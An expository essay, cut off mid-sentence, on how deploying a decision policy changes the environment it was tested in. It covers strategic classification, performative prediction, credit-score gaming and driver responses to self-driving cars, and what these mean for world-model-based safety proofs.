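# When Other Agents' Responses Make an Environment Depend on the Deployed Policy

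## Why a system's own deployment can change the world it was tested in

People, firms and other software often change their behavior once a decision rule that affects them is in use. Loan applicants rearrange their finances around a credit score, and drivers learn how a self-driving car behaves in traffic. Tests run before deployment can miss these changes because their data predate any response to the rule. Machine learning researchers study the effect as strategic classification, where people alter their recorded attributes to get a better decision, and as performative prediction, where a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. AI safety researchers encounter it when they try to prove properties of a system using a model of its environment.

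Credit scoring in the United States is a well-documented case. A cardholder can add another person to the account as an "authorized user", who may spend on the card but owes the bank nothing. Regulation B, a federal rule against credit discrimination, requires lenders to consider such accounts when the user is the holder's spouse. Credit files generally did not show which users were spouses, and Fair Isaac's FICO score weighted all authorized-user accounts the same as a person's own. From 2007, companies charged borrowers with poor records a fee to become authorized users on strangers' old, well-kept accounts. This changed the borrower's credit file but gave them no card or account number.

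Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, simulated the effect of buying authorized-user status on someone else's credit account in *Credit Where None is Due?*. To each of 232,467 credit records from 2003, they added an account opened in March 1987 with a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. Scores rose by an average of 6.9 points on a percentile scale from 0 to 100. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9, and more than a quarter of the 56,000 subprime borrowers moved into the near-prime range. The simulated account was unusually good, so these figures are closer to a ceiling than to a typical gain, and they do not show how many people bought such status. Fair Isaac had by then cut the weight of authorized-user accounts.

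In the same work, Avery and colleagues also checked whether authorized-user accounts helped to predict repayment on loans that people opened in the second half of 2003. The accounts helped slightly, and generally more for people with thin or short credit histories. A lender that validated its score on those data would have had a reason to keep counting the accounts. But people with thin or short histories also stood to gain the most from buying a place on someone else's account, and every such purchase weakens the link between the accounts and repayment that the 2003 data showed.

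The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised the general problem in 1928. He argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because a forecast published with authority would change the activity it described. He thought this set forecasts of social events apart from forecasts of natural ones, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). A prediction can make itself more or less accurate. A platform that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely, while a traffic service that reports an empty road sends drivers onto it. Robert Lucas later made a related argument, now known as the Lucas critique, against the models economists used to compare policies. In AI safety, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the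 data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour.

### Policies, mechanisms and world models

We can state the problem exactly using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step, the environment is in a state *s*, which describes the situation, and the system takes an action *a*. The system picks its action using a rule called a policy, *π*, where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it picks *a* in state *s*. The environment then moves to a new state *s′* with transition probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). For a lender, the state is the information in the applicant's file, the action is the offer, and the next state records whether the borrower repaid.

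The deployed policy is the one in actual use, which others can observe or learn about. The mechanism is the distribution of outcomes given a situation and an action, such as *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, treats *P* as fixed, so the policy affects which states and actions come up but not what follows from them.

A world model predicts what happens next given the state and the action. Engineers sometimes write one by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers, but often a system learns one from data. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) uses the term for a learned forecaster of transitions and rewards that an agent plans with. Rawat also notes that economists use "model" to mean a specification of people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, together with an idea of equilibrium. A table of transition probabilities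 can perfectly reproduce how drivers behaved last year without containing anything about why they behaved that way, and we would need to know why to work out how they will behave around a new kind of car.

### What a safety argument takes from its world model

Tests can show that a system behaved well in the situations the testers tried, but some researchers want stronger assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof or a bound that anyone can audit, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the real *P* differs from the modelled one, the proof is still mathematically correct, but its conclusion may not hold on the actual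 road or in the actual loan market.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider an autonomous car that drives a million miles without intervention from its test driver. One might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles, but they note that this assessment might stop holding if human drivers start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system accordingly requires the world model to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. The framework therefore allows for other people's responses, but someone still has to model them.

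They also calculate how errors in a world model weaken a proof. If the model errs with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. With *ε* = 0.001 and a thousand steps, that is only about 37 per cent. An *ε* estimated from data collected before deployment also leaves out any errors that the deployment itself will cause.

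*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about programs that AI agents write, treats a program as verified if it meets its requirements in some model of the world. One reason it gives for doubting the model is that deploying the program may change how users or other systems behave. Evaluation can narrow the gap between model and world, but certifying that the gap is closed first requires explicit bounds on both the real world and what the stakeholders want. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, likewise holds that accurate prediction alone does not establish that a world model is safe, since errors can enter at many points, including the feedback that later updates learn from.

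### Changed visits, outside change and response

If a world model predicted well before deployment but predicts badly afterwards, there are at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

The new policy may simply visit different states while the environment's dynamics stay the same. A car that keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead spends more time in situations that were rare in the data, where the world model may be poor for lack of examples. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, class this as a data coverage problem and warn against reading it as evidence that the dynamics changed. More data from the rare states repairs the model, whichever policy collects it.

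The mechanism may also undergo exogenous drift, which is change that would have happened whatever policy was in force. For example, a recession raises defaults, or a new road layout alters how people merge. Newer data help here too, if the drift is slow enough for retraining to keep up.

An environment's transition probabilities can also change because other agents respond to the policy. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous non-stationarity and writes it as *P_π*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) ≠ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), where the subscript marks that the probabilities now depend on the deployed policy. The physics is the same, but the people, institutions and algorithms whose choices *P* averages over behave differently. When screening software enters hiring, candidates may adjust their résumés and recruiters may recalibrate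 their criteria. Pricing algorithms similarly learn against one another. Data collected before deployment cannot contain these reactions, however much there is, because they had not happened yet. The paper also argues that a more capable system gives others a stronger reason to adapt, because it exploits past regularities more aggressively. This is an argument from incentives in a position paper, and it does not establish how large the responses are in practice.

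A small invented example shows how easily a log can hide the difference. Let the state be the gap between a self-driving car and the vehicle ahead, either long or short, and let the car hold its speed. At first the gap is long 20 per cent of the time. Another driver cuts in with probability 0.10 when it is long and 0.02 when it is short, so cut-ins occur in 3.6 per cent of all intervals. Now compare two changes:

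- Changed visits (the gap is long 80 per cent of the time): 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.084
- Response (drivers learn that the car yields): 0.2 × 0.34 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.084

Cut-ins in the log could rise from 3.6 to 8.4 per cent either because the deployed policy changes how often long gaps occur or because other drivers respond to it. In the first case, the world model's cut-in rate of 0.10 for long gaps is still right, and any proof that used it still holds. In the second, the true rate is 0.34. Splitting the log by gap length can distinguish these two cases, but it can't distinguish a response from an outside change, since a month of holiday traffic could also raise the long-gap rate to 0.34.

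### Covariate shift and concept shift

Statisticians have two older terms for part of this, covariate shift and concept shift. Let *x* be the features a model uses and *y* the outcome it predicts. Covariate shift is a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of cases, while *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days and then used in snow. The images are unfamiliar, but what counts as a car is the same. Concept shift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), so the best prediction for an identical case changes. In the traffic example, the changed visits are a covariate shift and the response is a concept shift.

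These terms describe which part of the distribution changed, not what caused the change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) therefore combines them with a distinction between external and model-caused change, and its clinical examples show that deployment can cause either kind of shift. A system that sorts patients by urgency may change who arrives at which hour, which is a covariate shift. When a model flags patients likely to be readmitted and they receive follow-up care that prevents some readmissions, the relation between patients' features and readmission changes.

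That last case can occur without anyone responding to the policy, as in Fybish and Susnjak's example of a bank. The bank predicts a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which helps to cause the default. An analyst who records only the applicant's features sees *P*(default | features) change, but recording the rate as well may show that *P*(default | features, rate) stayed the same and the bank merely charged a different rate more often. The apparent concept shift then comes from leaving the action, here the interest rate, out of the log, which is one reason a world model has to condition on actions.

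Recording the action does not remove the problem when people buy credit history. If 100 people have files showing a long clean record, and 5 of them will default, the default rate for such files is 5 per cent. If another 50 people, of whom 10 will default, buy their way to the same kind of file, the rate rises to 15 in 150, or 10 per cent. This happens at any given interest rate and without any change in anyone's ability to repay. Fybish and Susnjak observe that research on strategic classification places the effect mainly in the features. Here a change in the features alone also changed *P*(*y* | *x*), because the same kind of file now covers a different mix of people, and buying credit history did not change whether they would repay.

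Unrecorded variables can do this without any strategic behavior. Barboza and colleagues describe a treatment that doctors give more often to severely ill patients. If the mix of severity changes and nobody records severity, the observed association between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as before. They conclude that drifts with different causes can be indistinguishable in the joint distribution of *x* and *y*. Wibowo and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an unknown source from interaction data alone.

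In real deployments, data change both because of the deployed model and for outside reasons such as seasons, markets or new laws. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at each moment as a weighted blend of two parts. One depends on the deployed model through a function called the distribution map, and the other drifts for outside reasons. The weight may vary over time. If a company deploys one policy on one date and everything is different afterwards, it cannot tell from the log how much of the difference came from each part.

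Comparing two policies in the same place at the same time avoids some of these problems. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) did this in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, using recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. They compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres ahead of the others. Because both groups come from the same traffic, a general change in driving habits cannot explain the difference. Differences in the situations the vehicles encountered might explain it, since cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car happened at higher speeds, but the gap difference persisted (7.51 against 9.25 metres) when the researchers matched the speed of the vehicle behind the gap. Other differences between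 the situations may remain.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers knowingly exploit a car that will not contest the gap, while others have come to see its smooth braking as safe. Gaps under 10 metres were more common ahead of the Waymo car (68.0 per cent against 51.8), but gaps under 5 metres were rarer (9.1 per cent against 14.4), so the behaviour was not uniformly more dangerous. A safety envelope fitted to traffic among humans would therefore underestimate how common gaps under 10 metres are and overestimate how common gaps under 5 metres are. The researchers recommend that motion planners add a buffer of at least two metres. A car with that buffer would behave differently from the one recorded, so drivers may adjust to it again, and the existing measurements cannot establish how they will treat it.

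## How people adapt to a decision rule

A decision-maker cannot learn from pre-deployment data how people will respond to a new rule, but can try to predict it from what people stand to gain and how much money or effort a change would take. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-move game. The decision-maker, called Jury, publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each case based on its features. The person being judged, called Contestant, sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change their features before Jury applies it. Jury succeeds when its decision matches the right answer for the original features. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game because one side commits before the other moves.

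Hardt and colleagues open with the example of school admission. The number of books in a household predicts how well the children do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy them without reading them. Hardt and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. They doubt that secrecy solves the problem, since rules leak, outsiders can infer them from past decisions, and regulators sometimes require disclosure.

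### Costs and best responses

Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the rule accepts features *x* and −1 if it rejects them, and let *c*(*x*, *z*) be the cost of changing *x* into *z*. A person's best response, Δ(*x*), is the *z* that maximizes *f*(*z*) − *c*(*x*, *z*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person facing rejection changes to the lowest-cost features that the rule accepts if that cost is below 2. Everyone else keeps their current features.

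The cost function therefore determines the whole response, and its shape determines how hard Jury's problem is. Hardt and colleagues call a cost function separable if each set of features has a value and a move costs the increase in value, with downward moves free. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. Jury can then do almost as well as possible by accepting everyone above a certain value, set high enough to allow for the people who will change their features to reach it. For general costs, even ones that behave like distances, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

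### A lending example

For example, a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant with score *x* repays with probability *x*. The lender breaks even when 60 per cent of borrowers repay, so it publishes a cutoff of 0.6. In its old data, 80 per cent of the 400 applicants who scored above 0.6 repaid.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 0.6. A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, raising a score costs 5 per full point, and a higher score does not improve the applicant's ability to repay. Nobody will pay to raise their score by more than 0.2. An applicant at 0.5 spends 0.5 to reach the cutoff and gains 0.5 overall. An applicant at 0.3 would have to spend 1.5 and does not try. Everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 raises their score to exactly 0.6.

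Those 200 people still repay at their original rates, which average 50 per cent, although the lender expected 60 per cent from people reporting 0.6. It now makes 600 loans, of which 420 are repaid, so the overall repayment rate is 70 per cent instead of the 80 per cent expected from the old data. Defaults rise from 80 to 180.

| Cutoff | Applicants respond? | Original scores of borrowers | Loans | Repaid | Repayment rate |
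|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No | 0.6 to 1 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 to 1 | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.6 to 1 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.7 to 1 | 300 | 255 | 85% |

A lender that foresees the response can set the cutoff at 0.8. Applicants who start at 0.6 or above can afford to reach it and those below cannot, so the lender gets exactly the borrowers it wanted. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* that this works for scores that are weighted sums of features, if each feature costs a constant amount per unit to change. Applicants then change only the feature that raises their score the most for the money. Raising the cutoff by the largest score increase that anyone would pay for restores the original decision for every applicant.

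The correction leaves the 200 people between 0.6 and 0.8 worse off. They would have got a loan under the old cutoff without doing anything, but now they spend an average of half the loan's value to get one.

The example also shows why the lender cannot learn a fixed repayment rate for each score. With a cutoff of 0.6, half of the people who report 0.6 repay. With a cutoff of 0.9, applicants at 0.6 stay where they are because the cutoff is out of reach, and nobody else gains by moving to 0.6. Everyone who reports 0.6 therefore really has that score, and 60 per cent of them repay. The file and the loan are the same in both cases, but the distribution of outcomes differs because the lender changed its rule. The notation *P_π*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) expresses this dependence on the rule.

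Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, give the general formula for features that people can change without changing the outcome. If *f* is the rule and *x′* the features that the decision-maker sees, then

*P_f*(*y* | *x′*) = ∫ [*p*(*x*) / *p_f*(*x′*)] *P*(*y* | *x*) d*x*,

where the integral runs over all original features *x* whose owners end up at *x′*. In words, the outcome rate at *x′* is an average over everybody who reports *x′*, weighted by how common their original features were. With a cutoff of 0.6, the people who report 0.6 come from the whole range between 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.9 they come from a single point.

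A lender that has the original scores and repayment records can use this formula to calculate the rate for any cutoff before deploying it, provided it also knows how applicants respond.

### Gaming and improvement

So far, applicants have changed only their scores. Suppose instead that they raise their scores by paying off debts, and that this makes them as likely to repay as anyone who had the higher score all along. With a cutoff of 0.6, the 200 applicants who raise their scores now repay 60 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.6 is accurate again. The lender gets back 440 of its 600 loans.

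The lender's best cutoff in this case is still 0.8, but for a different reason. The higher cutoff gave applicants who started between 0.6 and 0.8 a reason to improve further, so they now repay 80 per cent of the time, and 340 of 400 loans are repaid. Shrivastava and colleagues compare the cutoffs that minimize classification errors when there is a single feature. If people really improve, the best cutoff is never below the one for people who don't respond and never above the one for people who only game the rule, though it can equal either.

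The lender's records before deployment are the same in both stories, but the stories differ in whether changing the score causes repayment to change. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) base their definitions of gaming and improvement on this difference in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They combine an agent model, which gives each person's best response, with a causal model, which gives the effect of that response on the outcome.

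The running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company gets better engineers. If skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make applicants more skilled. Either explanation can produce the same correlation between contributions and skill in the company's data.

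Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule *f* brings about as

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y*],

where *Y* is the outcome that matters, such as skill or repayment. If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Since this is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement while some people get worse. A rule that lowers the average outcome counts as encouraging gaming, although "gaming" is an odd word for, say, applicants who neglect their studies to polish a résumé. Miller and colleagues also define improvement person by person, which avoids the averaging.

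Checking whether a rule uses features that cause the outcome does not always distinguish gaming from improvement. Miller and colleagues construct a case with a cause *X* of the outcome *Y*, and a feature *Z* that *Y* affects but that has no effect on *Y*. For example, *X* could be practice, *Y* skill and *Z* a test score. The rule rewards only the test score, and whether it raises or lowers skill depends on the cost function for changing practice and the score. If combining practice with test preparation raises the score with less effort than test preparation alone, people will practise and their skill will rise. With one cost function that fits the paper's formula, people raise the score by 1 and practice by 0.5, and average skill rises by 0.5. If practice and test preparation compete for the same hours, the same rule reduces both practice and skill.

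### Why good incentives need causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that bring about improvement must already have solved a causal inference problem.

A procedure that could find a decision rule that brings about improvement, or correctly determine that none exists, for any joint distribution of features and outcomes and any cost function, could also be used to find the direction of causation. For example, data might show that open-source work and skill are directly connected without showing which causes which. We could then give the procedure a problem in which skill is the outcome and the cost function lets people change only open-source work. If open-source work causes skill, some rule brings about improvement, so the procedure must return one. If skill causes open-source work, changing open-source work cannot affect skill, so the procedure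 must return that no such rule exists. Repeating this test for each connected pair would give the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, which observational data cannot in general determine.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change in the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds in a broad family of models, and they give an exception in which the cause makes the outcome more variable without changing its average. The theorem rules out a method that always works from observational data alone. They note that theirs are not hardness results, since causal inference is often possible, especially for someone who can run experiments. A company could also find a good rule by luck.

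Several earlier papers assumed cost functions that assign higher costs to changes that raise a person's real qualification by more, and zero cost to changes that don't raise it. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a function from data also requires knowing the direction of every causal arrow, so analysts who write one down are making causal assumptions, even if they don't say so.

A decision-maker who cares only about accurate predictions also has to consider whether people's responses change their outcomes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this on a data set of social network spam with simulated responses, in which one feature improved the outcome within the range of the data but worsened it beyond that range. A learner that anticipated people's movements but assumed that outcomes stay fixed had a predicted accuracy of 91.2 per cent and an actual accuracy of 84.0 per cent. Its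 rule had moved 7.2 per cent of cases from the positive class to the negative one. A method that also estimated the effect on outcomes, and retrained on people's responses over ten rounds, reached about 92 per cent. The test was designed to include the conditions for this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

Whom a strict rule harms also depends on whether people respond by gaming it or by improving. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) finds that when features cause the outcome, people may be better off facing a decision-maker who anticipates their behavior than one who does not. In the lending example with gaming, by contrast, the higher cutoff left applicants with an expense and no benefit.

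### If the lender has the costs wrong

The cutoff of 0.8 is right only if applicants can raise their scores by 0.2. If they can raise them by only 0.1, the cutoff shuts out the 100 people with original scores between 0.6 and 0.7, whom the lender wanted and who repay 65 per cent of the time. If they can raise them by 0.3, it lets in the 100 people with original scores between 0.5 and 0.6, who repay 55 per cent of the time. If they don't raise their scores at all, the lender turns away 200 good borrowers.

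Hardt and colleagues tested how much errors in the assumed costs matter, using 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half of the posts were spam. They assigned rough costs to changing each of 15 features, with a higher cost for removing a link than for changing the number of words. They then simulated spammers whose costs differed from those the algorithm assumed. Their classifier still beat a standard one, even when there was little gaming. This is encouraging for moderate errors, but it doesn't cover spammers whose responses don't fit any cost function of this kind.

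*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) traces two kinds of mistake in decision rules, which it calls over-defense and under-defense, to human psychology. It uses prospect theory, a model of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains and people misjudge small probabilities. Applicants who feel the effort of changing as a loss may not try, even when trying would benefit them. The result is over-defense, because the rule was designed to counter changes that never happen. Applicants who fear rejection may change more than they need to, which leads to under-defense if the rule was designed for the minimum change.

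### If people do not respond perfectly

*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports an experiment in which 100 participants were accurately told how a rule weighted its features and asked to respond to it. They advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation among parts of a college application. When there were two features of similar weight, 21 of 27 people found the best answer, but only 1 of 24 did when there were four features of unequal weight. People in the four-feature group gave the most important feature about four hours too few on average, and 18 of them spent time on the least important one, where any time was wasted.

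Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a firm can be worse off when people are bad at gaming its rule, because qualified people make mistakes too. If many of them stop just short of the cutoff, the firm rejects people it would have accepted if they had been better at gaming it.

Perfect responses would also bunch people at the cutoff and leave a gap below it. In the lending example with a cutoff of 0.6, 200 people report exactly 0.6 and nobody reports a score between 0.4 and 0.6. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that the standard model always produces this pattern unless nobody responds. The gap remains even when costs vary from person to person.

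Real data mostly lack the spike in scores at the cutoff that the standard model predicts. FICO scores from 2003 show no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, and Yelp restaurant ratings show none at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star. The credit evidence is inconclusive, because lenders use other information and different cutoffs, which would blur any spike. New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks while teachers could adjust their own students' scores, but these disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The standard model seems to fit people who know the exact cutoff and fully control the score. Few borrowers or restaurant owners are in that position, and in a field experiment in Kenya, responses were noisy even among people who could see the rule.

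The difference matters for a lender that keeps retraining. Suppose first that everyone responds perfectly and the cutoff is 0.7. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.7 all report 0.7 and repay 60 per cent of the time on average, so the lender breaks even on them. No one reports anything between 0.5 and 0.7, so the data give the lender no reason to move its cutoff. The cutoff is performatively stable, meaning the lender would choose it again based on the data that cutoff produces.

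Now suppose that one applicant in ten never responds. Only these people report scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and they repay as often as their scores indicate, so the lender lowers the cutoff to 0.6 to include them. The other applicants then cluster at 0.6 and repay half the time. The lender raises the cutoff just past them, they move up to meet it, and this continues until the cutoff is back near 0.7 and the cycle restarts. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove for a single feature that if any share of people, however small, does not respond and the rest respond perfectly, no stable cutoff exists and retraining keeps moving the cutoff back and forth in this way.

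They also compare the perfect-response model with every model in which people never spend more than acceptance is worth and never do worse when the cutoff drops. Under mild conditions, again with a single feature, the perfect-response model gives the highest optimal cutoff and the highest social burden, which is the average cost of reaching acceptance for people who deserve it. In the lending example, this average covers everyone who would repay, including those who find the cost too high, and it rises from 0.36 of a loan's value at a cutoff of 0.6 to 0.85 at 0.8. A lender that assumes perfect gaming when there is less of it loses good borrowers and makes the remaining ones spend more to be accepted.

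Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model of noisy response instead. Each person responds to the cutoff plus their own random error, with standard deviation *σ*, so some aim too low and others too high. This spreads out the spike and fills in the gap, so the distribution of features changes smoothly with the rule. If the rule's parameters move by a distance *δ*, the probability of any event changes by at most *δ*/(2*σ*). A rule is locally stable if no small adjustment would make it perform better on the data it produces. Because of this smoothness, such rules exist even if some people don't respond.

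A decision-maker could estimate *σ* by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is. The estimate applies to the next rule only if people misjudge that rule by about as much. A lender that switches from a simple score to a complicated one has no reason to expect this.

### If people cannot see the rule or foresee their score

The standard model assumes people fully know the decision rule, but hiding the rule may protect a decision-maker less than that assumption suggests. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated applicants who did not know the rule and followed advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 in five settings, including lending and hiring. In most settings, the applicants' average scores and qualifications rose at least as much as the standard model predicts. The advice spread effort more evenly across features and varied more from person to person,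 so the standard model predicted the average response better than individual responses.

Students don't know in advance what exam score they will get with or without extra work, and hiring someone to sit the exam costs about the same whatever the score. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) models this as imitation. An unqualified student either cheats or studies. A cheating student's score is drawn from the same distribution as a qualified student's, but the school catches the student with probability *ε*. Studying makes the student qualified with probability *q* and otherwise raises the likely score only a little.

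In this model, undetected cheaters and qualified students have the same score distribution, so no cutoff can separate them. A stricter cutoff can even make cheating more common. When *q* + *ε* is at least 1, the share of unqualified students who cheat rises steadily with the cutoff, because studying loses its advantage as acceptance becomes unlikely either way. When *q* + *ε* is below 1, the share rises to a peak and then falls. The lender in the earlier example could keep out unwanted borrowers by raising its cutoff from 0.6 to 0.8, but a school in this position would do better to catch more cheaters or help more students succeed when they study.

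## Dynamics that depend on the policy

Strategic classification derives people's responses from what they would gain and give up by changing. Decision-makers often know neither, and many responses are not attempts to beat a rule. For example, the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that drivers who take an empty road because of a traffic report are not trying to fool anyone. Performative prediction describes only the data that result from people's responses, not their reasons for responding.

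### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) introduced the framework and based it on a new object, the distribution map *D*. Let *θ* be the parameters of a model, such as the weights in a credit score, and let *z* = (*x*, *y*) be a case with features *x* and outcome *y*. The map assigns to each *θ* the distribution *D*(*θ*) of cases that the decision-maker meets after deploying that model. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that *D*(*θ*) is the same for every *θ*.

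Strategic classification defines one such map. Each pair in *D*(*θ*) comes from a person drawn from the original population, whose features *x* are replaced by their best response to the deployed rule and whose outcome *y* stays the same. If people improve instead of gaming the rule, *y* also changes, and a distribution map can include that change. A map can also be defined without a cost function or rational applicants. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe one in which rejected loan applicants copy some of their features from randomly chosen other people. In another, deployment changes the proportions of two groups among the users, but nobody in either group behaves differently.

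The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*),

where *ℓ* is the loss. The parameters appear twice because the model makes the predictions and also influences the cases. A test on old data uses the earlier distribution in place of *D*(*θ*), so it estimates a different quantity.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between performative stability and performative optimality with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a feature *x* is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + *θx*, and the true probability is 0.5 + 0.2*x* + 0.1*θx*. Before any forecasts are used (*θ* = 0), heads comes up 70 per cent of the time when *x* is +1, so a model fitted to that data has *θ* = 0.2. Deploying that model raises the true probability to 0.72.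 Repeated retraining then raises *θ* to about 0.222, where forecast and truth agree at about 0.722 and the model is performatively stable. But the squared error is lowest at *θ* = 0.25, where the model forecasts 0.75 and the true probability is 0.725. This model's forecasts are slightly wrong, but they are more extreme, which makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. The model is performatively optimal, meaning that no available model has a lower performative risk.

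Without some limit on *D*, a tiny change in the model could produce entirely different data. Perdomo and colleagues therefore assume that the map is *ε*-sensitive, which means that for every pair of models

*W*₁(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ′*)) ≤ *ε* ‖*θ* − *θ′*‖.

The right side contains the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. *W*₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the lending example, raising the cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 moves reported scores by an average of 0.03, so *ε* is at least 0.3.

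Sensitivity limits the size of a response but not its direction. Estimating *ε* takes data from at least two deployed models. Perdomo and colleagues also require the map to stay fixed over time, so that deploying the same model on two dates produces the same distribution. This excludes exogenous drift, which Lee and Zrnic had to add as a separate part of their blend.

### Policies that act repeatedly

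*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the framework from one-time decisions, such as scoring a credit applicant, to systems that act repeatedly, such as self-driving cars and recommender systems. Each action these systems take affects the situation they face next.

They replace the single Markov decision process with a family of them, one for each policy:

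*M*(*π*) = (*S*, *A*, *P_π*, *r_π*, *ρ*).

The set of states *S*, the set of actions *A* and the distribution *ρ* of starting states are the same for every policy. The transition probabilities *P_π* and the rewards *r_π* depend on the policy *π*.

The value of a policy now depends on two policies. Let *V*(*π*; *π′*) be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, from following *π* in the environment that *π′* brings about. A designer who evaluates a new policy *π* with data collected under an old policy *π′* estimates *V*(*π*; *π′*). Once the company deploys *π*, its expected discounted reward is *V*(*π*; *π*), which Mandal and colleagues call the performative value.

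Their smallest example has one state and two actions, and only the rewards depend on the policy. If the policy plays action A with probability *θ*, A's reward is 0.5 − *εθ* and B's is 0.5 + *εθ*. With *ε* = 0.2, always playing B gives an average reward of 0.5 per step. Playing A a quarter of the time lowers A's reward to 0.45 and raises B's to 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A learner who compared the two actions in that environment would stop playing A, and B's reward would then fall back to 0.5.

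*D*(*θ*) lets people react to a model's exact parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most settings, where people see only decisions or a few summary facts. Indexing by the policy avoids this problem. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, assume that the environment responds only to the policy, so two systems that behave identically produce the same environment.

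### Where the dependence comes from

The dependence on *π* arises because the state and the system's action leave out what other agents do.

Let *b* stand for the other agents' actions, and let *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) be the probability of the next state given what everyone does. These joint dynamics are fixed. The other agents choose *b* with probability *β_π*(*b* | *s*), a response rule that may depend on the deployed policy because they have watched it, read about it or learned from its effects. A world model that records only *s* and *a* averages over *b*:

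*P_π*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_*b* *β_π*(*b* | *s*) *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*).

The rewards are averaged in the same way. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same kind of average, in which a fixed transition function takes every agent's actions as input and the value of one agent's policy depends on the policies of all the others.

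Subtracting the formula for one policy from the formula for another gives

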